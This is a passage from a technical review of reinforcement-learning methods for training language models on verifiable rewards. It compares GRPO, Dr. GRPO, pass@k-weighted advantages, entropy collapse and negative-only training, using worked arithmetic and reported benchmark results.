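The fivefold weight at p = 0.01 applies in the large-group limit. In a group of eight, a correct rollout's advantage cannot exceed √(G − 1) ≈ 2.65, while the limiting formula would give it 9.95 at p = 0.01. Bay and Yearick derive the exact average for any group size. Under their formula, the prompt at 0.01 weighs only 1.4 times as much as the prompt at 0.5 when G = 8, and 3.4 times as much when G = 64.

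They also estimated the effect using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10 or above 90 per cent account for 13.9 per cent of the total update without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent.

The simulation replaced the language model with 6,000 independent prompts, each controlled by a single logit. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started hardest had reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO, compared with 0.88 without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Some of that lead may come from faster learning, because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the step at a given learning rate. The simulation also cannot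 show any harm to other prompts, because the prompts share no parameters.

### Groups in which every rollout agrees

When all the rollouts in a group are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. This happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of G = 8 attempts, the chance that all eight get the same result and give no signal is 66 per cent at a success rate of p = 0.05 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. Using the Big-Math success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight give no signal, falling to 17 per cent at G = 64. They treat 11.2 per cent as irreducible because Llama got all 64 recorded attempts at those problems right or all 64 wrong. This is too strong a conclusion for the problems it always got wrong, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent has about an even chance of 64 straight failures.

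The average update already accounts for these empty groups. A prompt at p = 0.05 gives no signal two times out of three and a larger-than-average signal the third time. These average to exactly (1 − 1/G)∇p when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. But the signal is irregular, so over a short run, a model may never receive an update from a hard problem that it can sometimes solve.

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider only groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In these groups, the mean overstates the success rate on hard prompts, because at least one rollout must have succeeded. For a success rate of p = 0.05 and a group size of G = 8, the group mean averages 0.149. When p is below 1/G, the mean is always too high, since it can't be lower than 1/G. On easy prompts, the mean understates the success rate, because at least one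 rollout must have failed. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

Yang and colleagues argue that models therefore learn too little from hard prompts, but the arithmetic only weakly supports this. At p = 0.05, a correct rollout has a true advantage of 0.95 and receives 0.83 on average, but the same shrinkage, by a factor of 7/8, affects every prompt. The larger error is in the wrong rollouts of the same groups, which receive −0.145 when their true advantage is −0.05. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, both errors disappear from the average once the empty groups count as zeros. Hard prompts therefore get enough weight if the objective is the success rate, but too little if it is the arcsine objective,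 because small groups remove most of the extra weight that objective would give them.

Yang and colleagues' remedy keeps a running estimate of how hard each prompt is for the current model and increases the advantages on hard ones. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The gains suggest that extra weight on hard prompts helps, whether or not it helps by correcting the bias.

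DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements to fill the batch. If the replacements come from other prompts, every prompt's expected contribution grows by the same factor, so the balance between prompts doesn't change. If the trainer instead keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, a prompt at p = 0.05 gets three times its former weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of this second version, the hardest prompts improved faster than under GRPO, but training required 3.5 times as many samples.

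### One baseline for the whole answer

GRPO's baseline estimates the success rate from the prompt rather than from the current prefix. The difference cancels on average, as shown earlier, but it cancels poorly within a group because the sample is small.

The earlier prompt has a success rate of 25 per cent, which one opening raises to 80 per cent. Before any scaling, a token after that opening receives about +0.75 when the rollout succeeds and −0.25 when it fails. If the baseline were the 0.80 success rate after the opening, the token would receive +0.20 or −0.80. The average squared advantage is 0.46 with the prompt's baseline and 0.16 with the 0.80 baseline, so using the prompt's baseline makes the updates much noisier for the same expected change. If only one rollout in the group takes this opening, it will probably succeed, and the update will then reinforce every token the model chose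 afterwards, even those that made success less likely.

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each prefix. Wang and colleagues found that the critic does this badly on long answers. The one they examined distinguished correct from incorrect solutions only near the end, so the advantages depended more on a token's position than on its contribution. Their algorithm, SPPO, trains a critic to predict the success rate from the prompt alone and gives every token the resulting advantage.

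The experiments used two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with scores averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 before training, 44.1 after PPO, 47.1 after GRPO with G = 8 and 48.1 after SPPO. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores, in the same order, were 52.5, 56.4, 57.4 and 58.1. In these experiments, a noisy but correct baseline did better than a prefix-level estimate that was often wrong. The comparison doesn't show how well an accurate prefix-level baseline would do.

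If every rollout in a group begins with the same token, that token's advantages add up to zero and it gets no net update. Fontana and colleagues note that this holds only if all rollouts carry equal weight. GRPO's factor of 1/L_i weights them unequally, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

### What Dr. GRPO removes

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. The advantage is then simply

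A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

and a constant replaces L_i in the average over tokens.

Dividing by length spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens. If two correct answers have 200 and 1,000 tokens, each token of the shorter one gets five times as much reinforcement. If both are wrong, each token of the longer one gets a fifth as much penalty. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that this bias pushes correct answers to be shorter and wrong ones to be longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, often taken as a sign of deeper reasoning, came from this bias. They found the same division by length in several open-source implementations of PPO.

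Length also affects tokens that all the answers share. Suppose a group has two answers that start with the same word, a correct one of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 400. Their advantages are +1 and −1, but after division by length the shared word gets 1/100 − 1/400, a net push upward. If the lengths were swapped, the word would get an equal push downward. In both cases the push comes from the difference in length and doesn't indicate whether the word was a good start.

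It is less clear whether removing the standard deviation helps. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that dividing by it breaks convergence guarantees that would otherwise hold, because the factor differs from prompt to prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and Yin, 2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size and proves that, under mild conditions, the normalised update converges faster than the unnormalised one. These claims are compatible, since an algorithm may still converge when one proof of its convergence no longer applies.

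In practice the difference is often too small to measure. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy was 0.526 with standard GRPO, and 0.529 and 0.544 with Dr. GRPO on two random seeds, so Dr. GRPO's average lead was smaller than the difference between its seeds. Ge and colleagues likewise found the normalisation schemes statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion parameters.

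Whether to divide by the standard deviation can matter a great deal when there is more than one reward. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, the model trained with GRPO produced the right format 76 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent before training. Without the standard deviation, the figure was 0 per cent, although the accuracy of the calls was almost the same. The guarantee of an unchanged direction does not apply here because the sum of two rewards is not a 0/1 reward.

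### Advantages aimed at pass@k

Since models often get several attempts at a problem, some researchers train directly for pass@k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give a general way to find out what such a method optimizes. Write the update from a group as

w₊(p̂)g₊ − w₋(p̂)g₋

where w₊ and w₋ are the weights that the method gives to correct and incorrect answers. In a large group, g₊ approaches ∇p/p and g₋ approaches −∇p/(1 − p). The update is then F′(p)∇p, with

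F′(p) = w₊(p)/p + w₋(p)/(1 − p)

so the method climbs the function F, which they call its surrogate reward. If both weights are p(1 − p), F′ is 1 and the surrogate is the success rate. A method without a baseline has w₊ = p and w₋ = 0, which also gives F′ = 1, in line with the earlier result that positive-only updates have the same average. GRPO's weights of √(p(1 − p)) give the arcsine.

The pass@k score for a prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and its derivative is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). To follow this gradient, an algorithm multiplies each rollout's advantage by the chance that k − 1 other attempts would all fail, which it can estimate from the rest of the group. With G = 8, k = 4 and a single correct rollout, the other seven all failed, so the correct rollout keeps its full advantage. For a wrong rollout, the other seven include the success, and the chance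 that three of them miss it is 20/35, so the wrong rollout keeps 57 per cent of its penalty. With six correct rollouts, any three others must include a success, so every advantage is multiplied by zero and the group provides no training signal.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed an alternative that rescales the GRPO advantages according to the group's pass@k score. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the surrogate for this method is (2/k)·arcsin(√(pass@k)). The table compares the slope F′ at two success rates with its value at p = 0.5.

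| Advantage | Surrogate reward in large groups | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin√p | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| GRPO times (1 − p̂) | arcsin√p + √(p(1 − p)) | 9.9 | 0.33 |
| Rescaled for pass@8 | ¼·arcsin√(pass@8) | 28 | 0.008 |
| Direct pass@8 | pass@8 | 119 | 0.00001 |

Direct pass@8 training barely updates the model on a prompt once the model solves it half the time. Chen and colleagues saw this as a drawback, so they blended the pass@k advantages with ordinary GRPO ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that unless k is small compared with the group size, the blend is almost identical to multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − p̂, the observed failure rate on the prompt, with hardly any explicit pass@k term left. The Kimi 1.5 developers did the equivalent by sampling prompts in proportion to their failure rate.

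On average, each of these methods still multiplies all the expected changes for a prompt by the same factor, so none favours a rare correct token over a common correct one. In the three-token example, where the success rate is 0.62, direct pass@8 training multiplies every expected change by about 0.009, so the rare token's decline and the common token's growth both nearly stop. Such training can preserve alternatives by making updates smaller before those alternatives disappear, but it does not restore alternatives that have already become improbable.

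### Rewards for being different

A more direct way to keep alternatives is to add a bonus when a rollout differs from the others in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that with this bonus, subtracting the group mean changes the direction of the average update. An unusual answer also raises the other rollouts' bonuses, because they now differ from it. This raises the group mean, so subtracting it cancels part of the credit for being unusual. In a group of two, both rollouts get the same bonus, so it cancels completely. The average update keeps a third of the bonus's effect on the true gradient at G = 4 and three sevenths at G = 8.

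Dividing by the standard deviation also changes where training ends up. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions with four possible one-letter answers, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus the diversity bonus. Because each answer was a single letter, they could read its probability directly from the logits and compare it with theory.

| Probability of the best answer | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
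| Mean subtracted, predicted | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| Also divided by standard deviation, predicted | 0.686 | 0.713 |
| Also divided by standard deviation, trained model | 0.695 | 0.717 |

The division changed the final probability by up to 0.19, and the trained model's result was within 0.01 of the prediction. The effect is erratic, and at G = 6 the two predictions agree to within 0.001. Here the division happened to offset some of the lost bonus, though according to Gao and colleagues' formulas, the policy with the highest average reward would give the best answer a probability of only about 0.54.

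Dividing by the standard deviation did not help when the same model was trained to reproduce the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to survey questions. With four rollouts per question, subtracting only the mean lowered the squared error from the untrained model's 0.197 to 0.181, but adding the division raised it to 0.207. With two rollouts, GRPO made the model collapse onto the majority answer with or without the division, and the error rose to about 0.5. The paper's corrected advantage, which credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to about 0.08 at both group sizes.

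## The view that training concentrates probability on what is already likely

Many researchers argue that RLVR mainly concentrates probability on answers that were already likely. Their argument starts from the factor π_v in the averaged update. When several tokens lead to correct answers, the most likely one receives most of the positive updates, so its lead grows and it receives an even larger share of the next updates. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026) adds that penalties only partly counter this because of the squeeze effect.

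The mild version of this claim is that trained models give less varied responses. The strong version is that they also lose correct answers the original model could find, and the evidence for this is much weaker.

### Fewer different tokens

Suppose K rollouts reach the same prefix and each samples its next token independently. The chance that none of them picks token v is (1 − π_v)^K, so the expected number of distinct next tokens is

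Σ_v [1 − (1 − π_v)^K]

In the earlier example, "factor", "expand", "square" and "guess" had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Eight rollouts from that prefix would try an average of 2.6 of the four tokens. If training moved the probabilities to 0.97, 0.02, 0.008 and 0.002, the average would drop to 1.2. *Beyond the Sampled Token* proves that, for K rollouts, this average falls to 1 as the top token's probability approaches 1, because the other tokens together add at most K times their combined probability.

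The proof assumes a fixed K, but a larger K can offset much of the concentration. With 256 rollouts, the concentrated distribution above would still yield 3.3 of the four tokens on average. The formula also counts both right and wrong tokens, so a lower number may just mean that the model has stopped making certain mistakes.

To test whether real training follows this pattern, Peng, Ren and colleagues tracked the average log-probability of the model's first-, second- and third-ranked tokens across all positions in its own answers. They trained Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on easy mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset. Under GRPO, the log-probability of the sampled tokens moved towards that of the top-ranked tokens, which means that the model chose its top-ranked token increasingly often. Positive-only training strengthened this shift, and negative-only training slowed it without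 stopping it. In the Qwen model, GRPO brought the average log-probability of the first-ranked token close to 0, which corresponds to a probability near 1. The averages for the second- and third-ranked tokens fell below −8 and −10, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 22,000.

Those last two figures look more drastic than they are. Most positions in a solution have only one sensible token, such as the second half of a word. If an absurd alternative there falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the average log-probability drops a lot, but the model loses nothing useful. The third-ranked token had a probability below 0.05 at more than 95 per cent of positions under every training method the paper compared. The ranks also come from the current model, so a token that rises from third place to first is then counted as first-ranked. The measurements therefore describe the shape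 of the distribution but don't show what happened to any particular token.

### Entropy and the covariance law

Entropy, H = −Σ_v π_v log π_v, measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues worked out what makes entropy fall during training in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

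The result follows in two steps from the softmax identity. The changes in probability add up to zero, so to first order ΔH = −Σ_v Δπ_v log π_v. Each Δπ_v equals π_v times the gap between the token's logit change and the average logit change, and substituting that gives

ΔH = −Cov(log π_v, Δz_v)

with the covariance taken over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. For the natural gradient, where the expected logit change is ηA(v), this becomes

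ΔH = −η Cov(log π_v, A(v))

and entropy falls when the likelier tokens also tend to have the higher advantages. The ordinary gradient has π_vA(v) in place of A(v), which gives likely tokens more influence.

Suppose a prefix has two possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the likely token is always right and the other always wrong, their advantages are +0.2 and −0.8, and the ordinary update changes the entropy by about −0.071η. If the unlikely token is the right one, the change is about +0.071η. Entropy then rises until the tokens are equally likely, and falls as the right one becomes more likely still. In both cases, entropy reaches zero if training succeeds completely.

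Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive through most of training and matched the measured changes in entropy. Training therefore mostly rewarded tokens that the models already preferred. A 2025 blog post on the paper describes runs on eleven open models from four families, with three algorithms and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Over the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance.

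Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between performance R and entropy with

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are constants. Reducing H from 1 to 0.5 improves performance by 1.07a, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0 adds only 0.65a. At zero entropy, performance reaches b − a and can go no higher. They conclude that models trade entropy for performance, and that training stalls when the entropy runs out. This fits the lack of signal from groups in which every rollout gets the same result.

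However, the curve describes runs in which nobody tried to preserve entropy, and the remedies that Cui and colleagues tested suggest that a model can improve while losing less entropy than the curve predicts. One of them, KL-Cov, adds a penalty for drift on the tokens with the highest covariance. Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary in a training library's documentation, KL-Cov also raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for Qwen2.5-32B.

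### What the objective asks for

Successful training also lowers entropy. In the earlier three-token example, the average update lowers entropy by about 0.052η per step while making a correct answer more likely. The objective is the expected reward, and a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that varies among ten correct answers. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) acknowledge this in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, one of the main papers supporting the concentration view. They note that higher accuracy on a single attempt does raise the expected reward, so a loss of variety is not in itself a failure of reinforcement learning.

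The loss of coverage matters when a reliable checker is available, because a user can then sample hundreds of attempts and keep whichever one passes. A user who asks a question once and takes the first answer is better off with the concentrated model.

Some evidence suggests that training concentrates probability faster than it improves accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that greater entropy collapse went with a greater mismatch between confidence and accuracy. This is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that probability moves only towards correct answers, because confidence would then grow in step with accuracy.

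*Beyond the Sampled Token* uses a toy problem to show clearly that correct alternatives can disappear. The policy picks three letters in a row from A, B, C and D, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward: ACD, ACB, BDC, BDA, CAB and DBA. After GRPO training, the policy produced almost only BDC. Its expected reward is as high as any other policy's, but it has lost five of the six correct answers. Under the exact average update, BDC and BDA would stay equally likely if they started that way, so sampling noise or unequal starting probabilities must have favored BDC over BDA.

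Adding an entropy bonus to GRPO kept all six sequences, but it also kept many wrong ones, and accuracy fell to 0.48. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* that a direct entropy bonus can also overshoot in language models, making entropy rise sharply. Peng, Ren and colleagues' method, CaSP, shares a small part of each positive update among the few most likely tokens and penalises the top-ranked token more heavily when the answer is wrong. On the toy problem, CaSP kept all six sequences with an accuracy of 1.00, so high accuracy there did not require losing variety.

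### Base models that overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence for the strong claim comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025). As Yao and colleagues summarise it, models trained with RLVR did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models had higher pass@k when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly concentrates a model's output on correct answers it could already sample.

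Peng, Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on several open models. The table gives scores in per cent before and after GRPO training. The six-benchmark rows are averages over mathematics tests, and the two logic-test rows are for a model trained on SynLogic puzzles.

| Model and test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Large k | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.4 | 27.0 | 1,024 | 80.8 | 76.7 |
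| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 1,024 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six benchmarks | 25.8 | 41.7 | 256 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, six benchmarks | 14.2 | 23.3 | 256 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, six benchmarks | 29.4 | 46.5 | 128 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (logic) | 42.4 | 54.4 | 128 | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic (logic) | 3.1 | 34.0 | 128 | 28.7 | 48.6 |

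With enough attempts, the original model overtakes the trained model in some tests but not others. On AIME 2024, the trained model was still ahead at 512 attempts (76.2 against 72.0), and the original model passed it only at 1,024. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the final gaps amount to about one problem. Llama showed no crossover on average. On BBH, the original model was ahead from four attempts onwards, but many BBH questions offer only a few possible answers, so a model that varies its guesses will eventually hit the right one. On SynLogic, the trained model was far ahead at every number of attempts tested. The original model rarely solved those puzzles in 128 attempts, and training made many of the answers it had missed easy to sample.

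*F-GRPO* (2026) provides a second replication, with a larger gap. GRPO with groups of eight raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 10.9 to 37.3 and lowered its pass@256 from 70.5 to 64.1. On three tests outside mathematics, pass@256 fell from 70.7 to 55.9.

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on k and on p, the total probability of all correct answers. If a model drops nine correct solutions and moves their probability to a tenth, p is unchanged and so is pass@k. The benchmark average can fall only if p falls on some of the problems. The crossover therefore shows that training made some problems harder for the model while making most of them easier. It does not directly show whether the model kept all its methods or only one for the problems it still solves.

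*F-GRPO* separates these effects by training a small model to navigate mazes. The checker accepts only one sequence of moves for each maze, so there are no correct alternatives to lose. Pass@k still declined during training. Across group sizes from 4 to 128, GRPO's final scores ranged from 65.6 to 75.8 at pass@1 and from 67.3 to 76.9 at pass@256. The 255 extra attempts hardly helped because the model had become nearly certain of its route on every maze, including those where the route was wrong.

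Concentration can produce the same result in mathematics. Suppose a model learns that algebra usually works and stops trying geometry. It will do better on most problems but fail on the few that need geometry, which the original model sometimes tried. A fall in pass@k doesn't show whether a model stopped solving problems for this reason or another.

### Rare correct proofs

To find out what happens to correct alternatives, researchers have to follow particular correct answers through training. He et al. did this with formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step, so a model can't get credit for a lucky final answer. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO for one pass through 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each, and tested it on 200 others. Pass@k improved clearly up to k = 16. The improvement then shrank, and at the largest values of k, up to 512, the trained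 model did worse than the original.

He et al. explain that to improve pass@k, training has to raise the probability of correct answers whose probability is around 1/k. Suppose training multiplies the probability of a correct proof by 1.2. If that probability was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises by ten percentage points, while pass@512 stays at about 100 per cent. If it was 1 in 512, pass@1 barely changes, while pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 per cent.

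They then checked whether GRPO does so. For each of the first 800 training theorems, they ranked the 32 sampled proofs by their probability under the original model and recorded whether each correct proof had become more probable by the end of training. Correct proofs that were more likely at the start gained probability more often. The least likely ones almost never did, even though the model had sampled them and been rewarded for them. He and colleagues call this rank bias, and they found it again in a small network that chose among 128 actions.

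The loss function does not obviously explain the bias. GRPO gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage, and He and colleagues note that making an improbable proof 20 per cent more likely increases the objective as much as doing the same for a probable one, while moving less probability. They suspect that the optimizer causes the bias. Updates on other theorems may be another cause. The model trained on each theorem only once, and the first 800 theorems, on which the bias was measured, came early in the run, so most of the change in their proofs' probabilities must have come from later updates on other theorems. If those updates taught the model a general preference for common proof styles, unusual proofs would become less likely on all theorems, including proofs the model had earlier been rewarded for.

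*F-GRPO* made a similar measurement in ordinary mathematics. It tracked a fixed set of correct answers that were improbable under the original Qwen2.5-7B, comparing their log-likelihood before and after training. The average fell at every group size tested, by 0.19 for groups of two, 0.68 for groups of eight and 0.52 for groups of 32. Together with the Lean results, this is direct evidence that correct answers with low initial probability become less likely during training, as the concentration argument implies.

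To correct the rank bias, He et al. propose an unlikeliness reward, which cuts the reward for the most probable correct proof in a group by a quarter and barely changes the reward for the least probable one. It reversed the bias when they combined it with two gradient steps per batch. The second step helps because clipping removes an answer's gradient once its probability has risen by a set ratio. Probable proofs reach that limit on the first step, so only the improbable ones contribute to the second.

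Of the 9,600 training theorems, the original model solved 7,707 without training. During a single pass of training, GRPO solved 7,860, GRPO with two steps per batch solved 8,008, and the version with both changes solved 8,065. The last two also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but in a separate run that penalty alone prevented the decline at large k without producing much improvement. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered accuracy at pass@1 and pass@2. It had a similar effect when *F-GRPO* tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, where pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 69.1 and pass@1 fell from 37.3 to 37.1.

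These remedies suggest that much of the damage comes from the training settings. In the same experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the learning rate raised pass@256 to 69.2, and a penalty for drifting from the original model raised it to 72.0, slightly above the untrained model's 70.5. With groups of two, it was 75.0. Pass@1 stayed between 36.2 and 37.8 throughout, so the model could make nearly all the gain in single-attempt accuracy without losing coverage.

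Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but only when answers are shorter than about 8,000 tokens, the set of training problems is narrow, and rewards are 0 or 1. Most of the evidence for concentration comes from such conditions. The Lean proofs had at most 512 tokens. Peng, Ren and colleagues capped answers at between 3,072 and 8,192 tokens and trained most of their models on a single dataset. Both studies used 0/1 rewards.

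## The view that penalising wrong answers preserves alternatives

If rewarding correct answers makes the most likely one gain probability at the expense of the others, one remedy is to only penalise wrong answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. A model trained only on its wrong answers improved almost as much at pass@1 as one trained with GRPO, and it kept the original model's pass@256. They argue that this happens because a penalty takes probability from a wrong choice and spreads it among the other plausible ones. Other researchers object that most of this probability can go to whichever token was already most likely.

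### One objective in two halves

Zhu and colleagues give correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, and split the expected reward accordingly. Positive-only training maximises the total probability of correct answers, and negative-only training minimises the total probability of incorrect ones. If p is the success rate on a prompt, the two losses are

L_positive = −p

L_negative = 1 − p

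averaged over prompts. They differ only by a constant, so their exact gradients are the same, as with the earlier baselines of 0 and 1. Any difference between the trained models has to come from something the average leaves out.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference with the gradient for a single sampled token. When token y appears in a correct answer, the logit changes are proportional to

π_y(1 − π_y), for the sampled token

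−π_yπ_v, for any other token v

and when it appears in a wrong answer the signs reverse. This is the logit rule derived earlier, multiplied by π_y, because they differentiate the probability itself and not its logarithm. The loss in their experiments divides by the token's old probability, which cancels the extra factor on the first step after sampling.

Proponents of this view argue that the factor 1 − π_y protects what the model learned in pretraining. Many tokens in a wrong solution are still grammatically correct, and the model usually gives them probabilities near 1. Penalising a token with probability 0.99 lowers its logit by 0.01η, a fiftieth of the drop for a token with probability 0.5. The other logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so plausible tokens rise more than implausible ones. The updates on a problem stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on it.

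An entropy bonus also spreads probability, but less selectively than a penalty does. In the earlier four-token example, "factor", "expand", "square" and "guess" had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Penalising "factor" raises the logits of "expand", "square" and "guess" in the ratio 30 : 8 : 2. The entropy gradient raises them in the ratio 7.7 : 12.6 : 5.9, so "square" gets the largest increase and "guess" gets about three-quarters as much as "expand". If "guess" doesn't lead to a correct answer, the probability the bonus adds to it is wasted.

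### Training on one half

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Each batch had 1,024 problems with eight rollouts each, and the two one-sided methods discarded the rollouts they did not use. After training, they sampled 256 answers to each test problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 scores in per cent.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
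|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

The MATH column is the most reliable because the other two tests have only 30 and 40 problems. On MATH, negative-only training raised pass@1 by 12.5 points and did not change pass@256. Positive-only training raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7, and it was already behind the untrained model at four attempts. This is good evidence that negative-only training preserves the untrained model's coverage, but the only evidence that it extends coverage is a gain of two problems on AIME 2025.

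Entropy on the MATH test set followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly under positive-only training, stayed close to the original under negative-only training, and fell to levels in between under PPO and GRPO. Positive-only training also produced the largest share of training problems on which all eight rollouts were correct, although its test accuracy soon levelled off. (PPO and GRPO had a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which the one-sided methods lacked, so the comparison with them is not perfectly clean.)

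The Qwen3-4B experiment shows more clearly where the freed probability goes. This model has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent that the untrained model scored with thinking switched on. GRPO reached 93.9 per cent. Positive-only training produced no improvement, and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC 2023. Penalising mistakes was enough to bring out a better way of solving these problems that the model already had, while rewarding successes strengthened the methods it was already using in the weaker mode.

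### Weighted-REINFORCE as a choice of baseline

Negative-only training was slightly behind at pass@1, and Zhu and colleagues report that its performance declines noticeably if it continues for hundreds of steps. Their remedy, Weighted-REINFORCE, still rewards correct answers but scales that reward down to λ = 0.1. It matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH, had the best AIME 2025 score at every k above 1, and did not decline in long runs.

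The method is equivalent to ordinary REINFORCE with a high baseline. Rewards of λ and −1 equal 1 + λ times the advantages from 0/1 rewards with a baseline of

b = 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1 the baseline is 0.91, compared with 0 for positive-only training, 0.5 for plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1, and 1 for negative-only training. The average update is the same for all four except in size. Their differences resemble those in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues, where low baselines made a policy commit to the actions it was already taking and high baselines kept it trying others.

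When the model always solves a problem, negative-only training has no wrong answers to penalise, so it leaves the model's answers to that problem alone. Positive-only training still raises the probability of whichever correct answers it samples. These updates average out to zero, but over a real run chance can favour some correct answers at the expense of others.

The baseline also affects the noise in the updates. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate of p, the average squared advantage is p for positive-only training and 1 − p for negative-only training. On a problem with a success rate of 80 per cent, these values are 0.8 and 0.2, so negative-only training makes the same expected update with much less noise. At 10 per cent, they are 0.1 and 0.9, so positive-only training is less noisy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63 per cent of the MATH test problems at pass@1 before training, so Zhu and colleagues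 tested penalties in conditions where they work relatively well.

### Negative-only GRPO

Yao and colleagues applied the same idea to GRPO by keeping only the rollouts with negative advantages, a variant they call GRPO-N. Their most striking result is on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.7 per cent at pass@256 after GRPO-N. It scored 46.7 per cent both before RL training and after standard GRPO, a difference of six problems out of 30.

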